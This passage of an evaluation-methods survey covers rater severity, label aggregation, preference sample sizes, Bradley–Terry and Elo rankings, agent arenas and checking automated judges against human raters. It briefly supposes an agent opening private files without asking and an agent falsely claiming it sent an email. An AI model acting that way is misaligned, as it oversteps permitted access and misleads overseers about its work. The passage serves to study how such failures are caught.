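Results on real labels are less impressive. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six sets of images, music and text with known answers. Models that estimate both the annotators' ability and the items' difficulty did best on four of the six, but by small margins. Dawid and Skene's method did well on photographs of similar-looking animals, where people confuse particular pairs of species.

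All these methods fail when raters share their mistakes. Dawid and Skene assumed that raters' errors are independent given the true label. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled four datasets. Dawid and Skene's method was 1.3 points less accurate than majority vote on one dataset, 0.8 points more accurate on another and almost the same on the other two. In 51 cases all nine models were wrong, so no weighting of their labels could have produced the correct one.

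Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy is especially risky when the minority is correct. Suppose that five raters judge 100 episodes, and that in 20 of them the agent breaks a rule in a way that is easy to miss. Two raters notice and fail all 20, the other three pass them, and everyone agrees about the remaining 80. Because the majority passes the 20 episodes, in the next step the three inattentive raters appear perfectly accurate and the two careful ones only 80% accurate. If the accuracy of the three is estimated at 99%, the calculated probability that each of the 20 episodes was a success is above 99.99%. The original votes showed a 3–2 split, but the weighted result does not.

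Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of rater ability may be biased against people with valid minority views. The best protection is to estimate raters' accuracy from reference episodes with known verdicts. Even a few episodes containing the hidden violation would show which raters were missing it. Without such episodes, the team should read the reasons given by low-weighted raters before accepting the weights. The team also needs a record of who gave each label, which public benchmarks often omit, according to Pandita and colleagues.

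Turning probabilities into verdicts throws away information that is useful for comparing agents. If 60% of raters would pass each of an agent's episodes, a large panel will pass all of them by majority vote. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses Dawid and Skene's probabilities without converting them into verdicts. An episode with a 70% probability of success adds 0.7 to the agent's total, and partial successes can earn partial credit.

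They tested how much rankings changed when they used only some of the raters. Their method gave the most stable ranking on a set of answers by six language models, where all the raters agreed on only 17% of the answers. On two other sets, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, and on a small medical set their method was slightly less stable than majority vote. These were again ratings of text. Stability is a limited goal, because a method that always relied on the same mistaken raters would be very stable. In the simulations, where the true labels were known, Dawid and Skene's ordinary verdicts came closest to those labels.

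Dawid and Skene's method is designed for categories. *AGORA* (2026) points out that it is the wrong model when the underlying quality is continuous, so the models described earlier are better suited to scores from 0 to 10.

### Is severity an error?

Adjusting for severity seems to treat severe raters as wrong, but a severe rater may have the most experience or be the only one who takes the instructions seriously. Raising that rater's scores to match the others replaces a considered standard with the average of the raters the team happened to hire.

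In a comparison of agents, the adjustment removes the effect of who scored which episodes without deciding whose standard is right. In the opening example, A scores 8 and B scores 6 by the lenient rater's standard, and A scores 6 and B scores 4 by the severe rater's, so A leads by two points either way.

The reply does not apply to certification. If the pass mark is 6.5, A passes by the lenient standard and fails by the severe one, and the adjusted score of 7 reflects only the midpoint between the two standards. A certifying body has to choose its standard in advance. One way to apply it is to define the average severity of a named expert panel as zero and adjust everyone else's scores to match.

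It also doesn't cover raters who are severe towards only one agent. Suppose the severe rater marks B down for opening private files without asking, which the lenient rater hasn't noticed. A model with one severity value per rater will remove part of that objection as general harshness. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that poor fit should be treated as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured, not as a fault to remove by adjusting the model. In this example, examining the poor fit would lead the team to discover that B opens private files without asking.

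A study should publish the raw gap between the agents, the gap adjusted for rater differences, and the gap for each rater. If the adjustment changes which agent scores higher, the result depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Collecting more ratings, with each agent's ratings split evenly among the raters, will settle the question more convincingly than arguing about which model to use.

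## Preference studies: how many comparisons, and how to rank agents

A study can avoid most corrections for rater severity by showing each rater two episodes and asking which is better. The simplest result is a *win rate*, the share of votes one agent wins against another. Two equally good agents should each win about half the votes, so a study needs enough votes to tell a real lead from an even split.

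### Sample size for two agents

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of votes needed to detect a true win rate *p* is

***n* = {[0.98 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))] / (*p* − 0.5)}²**

A single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the agents are equal, and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) if the true win rate is *p*. The two terms in the numerator are these standard deviations multiplied by 1.96 and 0.842 respectively, the same constants that gave the multiplier of 2.8 for numeric scores. For a win rate of 60%, the numerator is 1.392, and (1.392 / 0.1)² gives 194 votes.

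| True win rate | Independent votes, no ties | With 40% ties | With 20 votes per rater, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 79 | 92 |
| 60% | 194 | 324 | 379 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,305 | 1,527 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. A win rate of 52% would take about 4,900.

A tie favours neither agent, so only votes with a winner count towards the required *n*. If a share *t* of votes are ties, the study needs *n*/(1 − *t*) votes in total. With 40% ties, a 60% win rate among the remaining votes means A wins 36% of all votes and B wins 24%.

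Some analysts count each tie as half a win, which makes A's win rate 56%. The formula would then give 543 votes, far more than the 324 needed, because it assumes that every vote is a full win or a full loss and ignores the lower variance that half-wins produce. Letting raters choose between "both good" and "both bad" also helps, since a tie between two failures means something different to a developer from a tie between two successes.

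### Repeated votes by the same rater

The sample-size formula assumes independent votes, but one person's votes tend to favour the same agent. If each rater casts *m* votes and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

**1 + (*m* − 1)ρ**

With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the number of votes needed to detect a 60% win rate rises from 194 to 379. With two votes per rater, it rises only to 204.

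Even a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to sizeable differences in taste between raters. If A wins 60% of votes overall, individual raters' win rates for A would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so some raters would prefer A 80% of the time and others only 40%.

Dividing the number of votes by the factor gives the *effective sample*, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. However many votes each person casts, the effective sample can't exceed the number of raters divided by ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, five raters can't provide more information than 100 independent votes, which is fewer than the 194 needed to detect a 60% win rate.

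Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*, collected 243 human judgements of simulations that coding agents had built from videos. Twelve raters made about 20 judgements each. If the correlation between judgements by the same rater was 0.05, the effective sample was about 124. The judgements also covered only 39 cases, so about six people judged each case, and anything unusual about a case affected all its judgements.

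### The Bradley–Terry model

When a study compares several agents, researchers need to combine the results of many pairings. They usually use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each agent one score.

The model assumes that a rater perceives the quality of agent *i*'s episode as the agent's general quality, θᵢ, plus a random amount. The rater votes for whichever episode seems better. If the difference between the two random amounts follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

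**P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)] = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)**

where *s* = e^θ is the agent's *strength*. The odds of *i* beating *j* are therefore *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ, and odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

To estimate the strengths, the analyst looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With those values, the number of wins that the model predicts for each agent equals the number it actually had. One simple procedure gives every agent the same strength at first, then repeatedly replaces each strength with

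*s*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ / Σ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)]

where *W*ᵢ is the agent's number of wins, *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of votes between *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over the agent's opponents.

Suppose A beats B in 20 votes out of 30, and B beats C in 150 out of 200. B has won 70% of its votes and A only 67%, so a table of win rates would put B first. The model puts A first, with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, because it accounts for the weak opponent behind most of B's wins.

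This happens with real votes too. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models that analyse data. MiMo V2.5 Pro has a higher rating than GPT-5.6 Luna, although it won 38.1% of its votes and Luna won 38.9%. The difference in rating is small enough to be due to chance.

Only differences between the θ values affect the predictions, so analysts can choose any scale. Many use the scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 35 points means a 55% win rate, and 70 points means 60%.

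The model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A study should therefore compare each pair's predicted and observed win rates. Large gaps suggest that a single score per agent leaves out something important.

### Elo and TrueSkill

*Elo* updates the scores after every vote instead of fitting them all at once:

**new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)**

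The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the Bradley–Terry probability. An agent rated 1100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1000. If *K* is 32, the higher-rated agent gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it loses.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) shows that this update is a small step towards the Bradley–Terry solution, based on a single vote. Its weakness is that the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If two agents start level and each wins one vote against the other, they should finish level, but with a *K* of 32, Elo puts the more recent winner about three points ahead.

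A fixed version of an agent does not change, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes is better than giving more weight to recent ones, which makes sense for chess players because their ability changes. CoArena, an online arena for agents that operate computers, shows users an Elo rating that updates as soon as they vote but bases its public ranking on a regular refit.

*TrueSkill*, which Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a standard deviation that expresses the uncertainty in that estimate. Agents usually start with a skill of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. After one vote between two new agents, ignoring the possibility of ties, the winner rises to 29.2, the loser falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. An agent's score changes more when its uncertainty is larger, so a new agent's score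 moves faster than an established agent's.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) prefers TrueSkill to Elo because it reports uncertainty and can handle comparisons of more than two agents at once. However, TrueSkill's standard deviation assumes independent votes, so it will understate the uncertainty if a few raters cast most of the votes.

### Choosing which agents to compare

A ranking needs comparisons that connect all the agents, just as adjusting for severity needs links between raters. But if an agent has won every vote, its best-fitting score is infinite. The standard condition for finite scores is that a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every agent to every other. New agents often don't meet this condition, so Kovuru and Jannu add a small penalty that keeps scores finite, and they withhold an agent's fitted rating until it has been in 30 comparisons. Without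 such a minimum, the penalty would largely determine a new agent's published score.

Votes between closely matched agents provide the most information. Each vote adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the information about the difference between two agents, where *p* is the probability that one of them wins. This is 0.25 when the agents are equal and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, so it takes nearly three votes on the uneven pair to provide as much information as one on the even pair. Even between equal agents, the margin of error is 68 points on the Elo scale used in chess after 100 votes, and 22 points after 1,000.

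CoArena's software more often selects pairs with an uncertain outcome and agents with few comparisons, but it gives every eligible agent some chance of selection. Without that chance, an agent whose early rating was too low because of bad luck could be dropped from testing, and the error would go undetected. Selecting pairs this way also makes raw win rates misleading, because strong agents are mostly compared with other strong agents.

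### Ties in a ranking

*RobotArena ∞* records ties but leaves them out of its Bradley–Terry model, while CoArena counts a tie as half a win for each side. In the earlier example, where A wins 36% of votes, B wins 24% and the rest are ties, dropping the ties gives A a lead of 70 points, and counting them as half-wins gives 42. The larger lead reflects only the votes that expressed a preference, while the smaller one also reflects how often people had none.

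A third method, which Roger Davidson published in 1970, estimates how common ties are. It makes the probabilities of a win for *i*, a win for *j* and a tie proportional to *s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ and ν√(*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ), where a larger ν means more ties. The model expects ties most often between agents of similar strength, so a high share of ties is evidence that two agents are close. Kovuru and Jannu acknowledge that such a model would suit an arena where about one vote in seven is a tie.

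### Confidence intervals for scores and ranks

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to bootstrap the votes, refitting the model to each new sample. This treats every vote as independent, so it ignores any correlation between votes from the same rater or on the same task.

A better method resamples both raters and tasks. Each vote's weight is the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its task was drawn. The resulting interval tends to be too wide when most of the variation comes from individual votes, but that is safer than one that is too narrow. If each task appears in only one comparison, resampling raters is enough.

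Kovuru and Jannu instead use a formula that groups votes by rater. It needs more raters than agents, and CoArena publishes no interval when there are too few raters. An invented example has five agents and 211 votes, each from a different person. The top agent's rating is 1140 (interval 1073 to 1206), and the second agent's is 1050 (interval 988 to 1111). If three people had cast the same 211 votes, the formula would give no interval.

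Ranks are also uncertain, so CoArena uses each agent's margin of error to draw a possible rating for it, sorts the agents by these ratings, and repeats this many times. In the example, the top agent comes first in 97.3% of the draws, and its published rank is "1 to 2". To decide whether one agent is better than another, the analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between their ratings, because the two agents' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

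### Rankings that no group of raters holds

Combining votes from raters with different tastes can produce a ranking that none of them would choose. Suppose half the raters slightly prefer agent A to agent B and strongly dislike C, while the other half slightly prefer C to B and strongly dislike A. Each pair of agents then splits the votes evenly, so all three tie, although no rater considers them equal.

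| | First group | Second group | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| B beats C | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| A beats C | 96% | 4% | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first by 147 points, with A and C tied. But the first group ranks the agents A, B, C, and the second group ranks them C, B, A. More votes would not change this, because the model correctly describes the combined votes.

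B may still be the right choice for a company that can offer only one agent, because nobody dislikes it much, but a company that can offer two would do better with A and C. The combined ranking can also place B above A when most raters prefer A. If four in five raters belonged to the first group, B would still beat A 55% of the time, because the second group's preference for B is much stronger.

Votes can also reflect qualities that have little to do with the task, such as an answer's length, style or position on the screen. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) compares blind voting to a taste test. Voters need no written definition of a good answer, which helps explain why blind voting is popular, but their votes do not record why one answer won. Findeis developed a method that searches votes for written rules that would explain them, and used it to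 detect biases and differences between groups of users. A simpler check is to ask raters beforehand what they value and fit a separate ranking for each group.

### The MineRL BASALT competitions

The MineRL BASALT competitions are a well-documented example of ranking agents by human votes. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, designed the first one. Agents played Minecraft, a game of exploring and building, and attempted four tasks that are hard to score with a program:

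- find a cave
- build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen in a village and put a pair of animals in it
- build a house in the style of a village without damaging the village

Under the design, raters read the task and saw example attempts of different quality. They then watched videos of two agents starting from the same point in the same Minecraft world and chose the one that did better. TrueSkill turned the votes into scores. The software was to pick the most informative pairs and continue until the ranking was reasonably stable.

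Shah and colleagues recognised that other raters would not give exactly the same votes, and that raters might give too much weight to unimportant features. They considered the second problem minor for a competition, because the teams aim to satisfy the raters. That reasoning would not apply to deciding whether to release an agent, where the raters' approval is only a guide to how well the agent will serve its users.

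In 2021 the organisers relied on a small pool of hired contractors, and 80% of the answers were draws. At that rate, detecting a 60% win rate among the votes that weren't draws would take 970 votes for a single pair of agents.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, held in 2022, which attracted 63 teams. This time the organisers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Candidates needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs, an acceptance rate of about 99%, and a score of at least 65% on a short test of Minecraft knowledge. The test asked, for example, which creatures can hurt a player. Someone ticking boxes at random would score about 50%, so the test mainly excluded people who did not know the game.

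Workers had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the explanations and removed 417 answers (about 12%) for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers.

| Task | Valid answers | Draws | Time limit per video (minutes) | Average time per answer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% | 3 | 5.0 |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% | 5 | 4.9 |
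| Animal pen | 914 | 44% | 5 | 5.3 |
| House | 731 | 44% | 12 | 6.3 |

The lower share of draws made the votes more informative, but the change of raters may explain the lower share just as well as any improvement in the agents. Draws were still common in the pen and house tasks, so the organisers collected extra answers for them.

The answer times suggest that workers did not always watch the videos in full. Two house videos could last 24 minutes together, and the organisers had expected each answer to take 15 minutes, but the average was just over six. Some videos may have been shorter because the agent stopped early, but many workers probably skipped ahead. They had a reason to hurry because they received a fixed $3.75 per answer. The whole evaluation cost $14,849, or $4.87 per valid answer.

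### The effective sample in BASALT

The 65 workers gave an average of 47 answers each. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same worker, the design effect is 1 + 46 × 0.05 = 3.3, so the 3,049 answers carry about as much information as 920 independent ones.

The work was also divided very unevenly: about ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, and the busiest gave 10% of the total. Milani and colleagues regard this as a healthy spread of workers. When workloads differ, however, *m* in the factor should be the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of answers, which gives busy workers more weight. If the busiest worker gave 305 answers, nine others gave 150 each and the remaining 55 shared the rest equally, *m* would be about 109, the factor 6.4 and the effective sample about 480.

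These figures are only a guide, because the answers covered many pairs of agents. A worker's opinion of one pair may reveal little about their opinion of another, in which case the correlation would be lower. But a worker who dislikes jerky movement will penalise the same agents repeatedly. An analyst could settle the question by estimating the correlation from the votes.

The answers were also spread across four tasks and 17 agents, including two human experts and an agent that acted at random. Each agent appeared in about 90 comparisons per task. The agents played in about ten worlds for each task, so the ranking also depends on how well each agent happened to suit those worlds.

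For the final ranking, the organisers rescaled the TrueSkill scores for each task to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so that no task counted more than the others. On average, the two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning team (GoUp) scored 0.73, and the random agent scored −1.35. Differences this large are unlikely to depend on which workers were chosen.

The contest for second place was much closer, with UniTeam scoring 0.13 and a team called voggite scoring 0.06. UniTeam was ahead on three tasks but behind by 0.53 on the waterfall task, the largest gap between them on any task. A different set of four tasks could easily have reversed the order.

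### The BEDD dataset

Milani and colleagues later released the 3,049 comparisons as part of BEDD, a dataset that also contains almost 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks. The workers had also answered more specific questions, such as which player took the better picture and which seemed more human. With these, the dataset has 27,905 comparisons.

The detailed answers contain information that the overall vote does not. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human experts did, but raters thought it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. These differences would be lost if the evaluation recorded only whether a waterfall existed.

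BEDD also suggests a check on the raters. The random agent should do badly on every question except which player did the least harm, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. If it does well on any other question, the raters are probably not paying attention or have misunderstood the question.

The agents are long out of date, but a developer can still compare a new agent with the stored videos without rerunning the old agents. Different people would cast the new votes, so it would be sensible to have them repeat some of the original comparisons to check that the old ranking holds.

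### Current practice

More recent evaluations let people choose the tasks. The ranking then covers a wider range of work, but it depends more on who takes part.

| | Who votes | Whose tasks | Votes per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT, 2022 | 65 screened crowdworkers | The organisers' | Usually one at most |
| *RoboArena* | Evaluators at seven institutions | The evaluator's own | One |
| CoArena | Users, sometimes including the person who set the task | The users' | One, or three for a random sample |
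| DSArena | The user who set the task | The user's own | One |

In *RoboArena*, evaluators made 612 double-blind pairwise comparisons of seven robot-control models. After each comparison, the same evaluator ran the other five models on the task and scored their progress. This produced 4,284 episodes and an exhaustive ranking of the models. The ranking from pairwise votes closely matched the exhaustive ranking, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks matched the exhaustive ranking less well.

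The check shows that a study can save effort by comparing pairs instead of running every model on every task. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because the same evaluators, tasks and some of the same episodes contributed to both sides of the check. The conventional test was at a disadvantage because it used different tasks from those used for the reference ranking.

The 612 votes are also only 29 per pair of models, enough by themselves to detect a 75% win rate. The Bradley–Terry model can detect smaller differences because it also uses indirect comparisons. *RobotArena ∞*, which runs its robots in simulation, collected more than 8,500 votes on six models, or about 570 per pair.

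The standard Bradley–Terry model treats all tasks alike, although a task that is too hard for both robots gives little information about which is better. *RoboArena* adds hidden task types to the model, each with its own difficulty, and allows each robot to be better or worse at each type. A's probability of winning is the probability that A succeeds and B fails, averaged over the types. The model estimates all of this from the votes alone, and its ranking was closer to the exhaustive ranking than the standard model's was.

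Evaluators regularly gave two robots the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently, so votes can capture differences that scores miss. But only one person voted on each comparison, so the results don't show whether another evaluator would have agreed. Evaluators can also earn tests of their own models by testing other people's, which gives some of them an interest in the outcome. Hiding the models' identities limits the risk of biased votes, but the researchers did not test the effect of deliberately misleading ones.

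**Computer use.** CoArena, which Kovuru and Jannu described in September 2026, is the only one of these systems designed to collect repeated judgements of the same comparison. Two agents carry out a user's task at the same time on identical computers. A judge then watches both recordings without knowing which agent is which, and can choose one, declare a tie, reject both or decline to judge. The software assigns three judges to a random sample of comparisons. It draws the sample before the agents start rather than relying on tasks that happen to attract several judges, which might be unusually short or popular.

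The three votes produce a single result, so these comparisons don't count three times in the ranking. A side wins only if it gets more than half of all votes, including votes for neither side. If someone else has judged the comparison, the software ignores the vote of the person who set the task. It also removes votes cast too quickly for the judge to have read both results, and gives less weight to judges who keep choosing the same side of the screen.

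These rules are sensible, but CoArena reports no measured results to show how well they work. All its numbers are invented, simulated or calculated from assumptions. It also predicts that in a new arena a few people will cast most of the votes, many of them on their own tasks. One of the exclusion rules drops any comparison in which the user stops one of the agents early. This could favour slow agents, because they would not be penalised when people give up on them.

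**Data analysis.** DSArena, published in November 2026, reports results from 2,038 votes that 779 users cast on 12 language models over four months. Each user supplied a task and data, then chose between two complete analyses with the models' names hidden. Claude Opus 5 came first with a rating of 1858, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval 73 to 196). That lead implies it would win about 68% of votes between the two. The models in fifth to seventh place were within 18 points of each other, too close to rank.

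Sun and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling votes instead of users. This probably makes little difference, because users cast only 2.6 votes each on average. If votes by the same user had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would increase by a factor of 1.08 and the intervals would be about 4% wider. A few very active users would raise that factor. Still, DSArena's 2,038 votes probably provide more independent information than BASALT's 3,049, because they came from many users who each voted a few times.

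DSArena also required users to pick a winner, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Nobody judged the same pair of analyses twice, so we can't tell from the votes how much users agree. Each user chose one of the two models before the platform added the other. If people choose a model for the kind of work it does best, its rating will be too high, and the Bradley–Terry model won't correct this because it adjusts only for the opponent.

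Users know what they wanted from their own data, but they may not notice statistical mistakes. Sun and colleagues found 37 comparisons in which three language models all rated one report as more correct and the other as having better figures. Users chose the report rated more correct in only 15. The sample is small and some of the models' ratings may be wrong, but a developer who needs accurate analyses should still have experts check some of the winning reports before relying on the ranking.

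## Using human ratings to check an automated judge

Large agent evaluations now commonly have a language model score every episode, while people score only a sample to check the model. The main reason is that there are too many episodes for people to score them all. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI assistants on 3,000 requests each, producing 75,000 responses. People rated 900 of these, about five times each. Rating every response that many times would have taken 390,000 ratings.

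Evidence that an automated judge works depends on the human ratings used to check it, including their errors. If the judge is right about every episode and the raters are right about 90%, the check will show only 90% agreement, and the judge will look worse than it is. Errors that the judge and the raters share make the judge look better than it is, because the check counts them as agreement. This happens, for example, when both accept an agent's false statement that it sent an email.

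### The limit set by human reliability

A human score reflects the quality of the episode plus rater error, which the judge cannot predict. If the human scores have a reliability of ρ, then

**correlation(judge, human scores) = correlation(judge, quality) × √ρ**

A judge's correlation with quality can't exceed 1, so its correlation with the human scores can't exceed √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of those scores. In the earlier pilot, one rating had a reliability of 0.50 and the average of five had 0.83, so the highest possible correlations are 0.71 and 0.91. A judge that correlates at 0.80 with quality will correlate at 0.57 with single ratings and 0.73 with averages of five, so the same judge looks better when the human scores are more reliable.

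Dividing the measured correlation by √ρ recovers the 0.80. The estimate of ρ is uncertain too, so a study should also report the uncorrected correlation.

These limits apply when different people score different episodes. If the same raters score every episode, the limits are 0.76 and 0.93, based on the pilot's consistency figures. A judge can exceed the limit if it has learned the particular raters' errors, for instance because its developers tuned it on the same ratings. "Quality" here means the average opinion of all possible raters.

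### A fair human baseline

To know whether a correlation of 0.57 is good, researchers need to know how well a person would do on the same test. The fair comparison leaves out one rater at a time:

1. Set aside one rater's scores.
2. Measure how well that rater agrees with the average of the remaining raters.
3. Measure how well the judge agrees with the same average on the same episodes.
4. Repeat for every rater and average the results.

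Evaluators often compare the judge with the average of the whole panel but compare human raters with each other in pairs. This makes the judge look better relative to people than it is, because an average contains less error than one person's ratings. In the pilot, two raters correlate at 0.50, while a sixth rater would correlate at 0.65 with the average of the other five. A judge no better than an ordinary rater would therefore seem to beat people by 0.15.

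In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts rated an AstraZeneca agent's answers to 30 questions. The best automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts' majority vote more closely than pairs of experts agreed with each other. Granqvist et al. warn that this comparison is not symmetric, because a majority vote removes some of the individual experts' errors.

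Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested agents that read images and operate more than 500 software tools. Three experts labelled the same 100 episodes as passes or failures without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed 89% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.782. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched the experts' majority verdict in 86 episodes, with a kappa of 0.709. A very accurate judge could agree with the majority of three experts more closely than the experts agree with one another, so 0.782 is not the ceiling that Ma and colleagues call it.

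The published figures allow a fairer comparison. The pairwise agreement rates imply that the experts split two to one on 16 episodes. The judge disagreed with the majority on 14 episodes. If the experts had split on at least 13 of those, the judge agreed with individual experts as often as they agreed with each other (89% of the time). If the experts were unanimous on all 14, the judge agreed with individual experts only 81% of the time.

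The comparison can also be unfair if raters discuss each episode and settle on a verdict, because the verdict contains fewer slips than their original scores. Researchers favour the judge if they test it against these verdicts but take the human baseline from the original scores. For a fairer baseline, they can test a new rater, who took no part in the discussion, against the same verdicts.

Some studies test the judge only on episodes where people agreed. *LPS-BENCH*, for example, left out six disputed records. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 80 clear episodes and 60% of 20 disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but a test on the clear episodes alone gives 95%. Because those episodes were selected for agreement between raters, they also can't be used to measure how well a person would do.

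### A judge that agrees better than people do

HumanAgencyBench has the largest human sample of the studies in this section. It covers assistants' written replies to single requests, not actions in an environment, and tests six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. The judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each reply at ten points and makes deductions for faults listed in a rubric.

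In a preregistered study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies, averaging 5.2 ratings per reply. The researchers gave them materials as similar as possible to the automated judge's, included attention checks and had them explain the faults they found.

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the mean human score | 0.583 | 0.541 to 0.623 |
| One crowdworker with the mean of the others | 0.320 | 0.296 to 0.344 |

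The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the judge is compared with the mean of all the human ratings while each human is compared with the mean of the others, which includes one fewer rating. This advantage is too small to explain the gap. If we treat the alphas as rough correlations, a single crowdworker's rating has a reliability of about 0.2, and o3 predicts average opinion about as well as the mean of five crowdworkers.

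Sturgeon and colleagues take the result as evidence that the judge performs well relative to crowdworkers. When they inspected the disagreements themselves, they tended to agree with the judge, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. Their explanation is plausible, but they also designed the rubric, so they may have applied it the same way the judge did.

The same figures could also come from a judge that matches the average rating but misses a real disagreement among the raters. Suppose a user asks an assistant to act as a mentor, and it agrees. Three people consider this harmless and give it a 10, while three think it encourages dependence and give it a 2. The mean is 6, a score that nobody gave. A judge that gives a 6 matches the mean exactly, while each person's rating is 4.8 points from the mean of the other five.

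Alpha can't distinguish this from careless rating, but having the crowdworkers rate some replies twice could. Agreement between four language models, at alphas of 0.72 to 0.80, doesn't settle the question either, because the models may share a standard that many people do not.

The distinction matters less for ranking assistants by average opinion, but a developer who wants to avoid replies that a third of users would find harmful needs the individual ratings. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat crowdworkers' ratings as ground truth and recommend further studies with experts such as teachers.

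### Errors that overall agreement hides

An automated judge can agree well with people overall and still distort a study's main result. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone filled with one fictional person's data. Four annotators checked 128 episodes by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, matched their verdicts 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. On 1,094 separate criteria, such as whether the agent had opened the right app, kappa was 0.69.

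The annotators' shares of 47, 28, 27 and 26 episodes add up to 128, so each episode seems to have had only one human rater. The study therefore has no measure of agreement between humans to compare with the judge's agreement. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, but they rated different episodes, so the lowest value could reflect an erratic annotator or harder episodes.

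The judge's errors depended on the type of task. This table treats the human verdicts as correct.

| Task type | Episodes | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Several apps | 58 | 0 | 5 |
| Memory and personal data | 44 | 3 | 3 |

The errors nearly cancel overall, but the judge overstated success on one-app tasks by about 12 percentage points and understated it on multi-app tasks by about 9. The judge marked the agent successful on 82% of one-app tasks and 37% of multi-app tasks. If the sample is typical, judge error accounts for about 20 points of that 45-point gap. This estimate depends on only eight errors, but they would split this cleanly by task type about once in 56 times if task type made no difference.

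The judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but was wrong on 15% of the criteria about whether the agent had reported the right answer. Using a larger model, the full GPT-5.4, did not help. It had a kappa of only 0.51 and failed 27 episodes that people had passed.

The judge in Ma and colleagues' study was also strict. It failed 12 of the 44 episodes that the experts' majority had passed, and passed only 2 of the 56 that they had failed. The researchers therefore describe its success rates as lower bounds. The error rates also allow a correction:

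**corrected rate = (judge's pass rate − 0.036) / (0.727 − 0.036)**

Here 0.036 is the share of failures that the judge passed, and 0.727 is the share of successes it passed. The correction raises the best agent's reported success rate from 48.8% to about 65%. The 95% interval is 56% to 83%, counting only the uncertainty from the 12 wrongly failed episodes. The judge's strictness may therefore explain the finding that even the best agent completes fewer than half the tasks. The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every agent.

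Ma and colleagues used a second judge to check whether the simulated users in their tests behaved plausibly. The judge agreed with one annotator 77% of the time, but kappa was only 0.142. The annotator had found only ten failures, and the judge caught four of them. Because failures were so rare, a judge that approved every simulated user would have agreed with the annotator 90% of the time.

Granqvist and colleagues found that the direction of their automated judge's bias depended on the quality being rated. The judge was stricter than the experts on completeness in all seven cases where they differed, and more generous on clarity in all four. It gave full marks for clarity to an answer that was only a software error message, because the rubric defined clarity by layout alone. Rewriting that definition would probably help more than switching to another judge.

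### Consistent judges and similar averages

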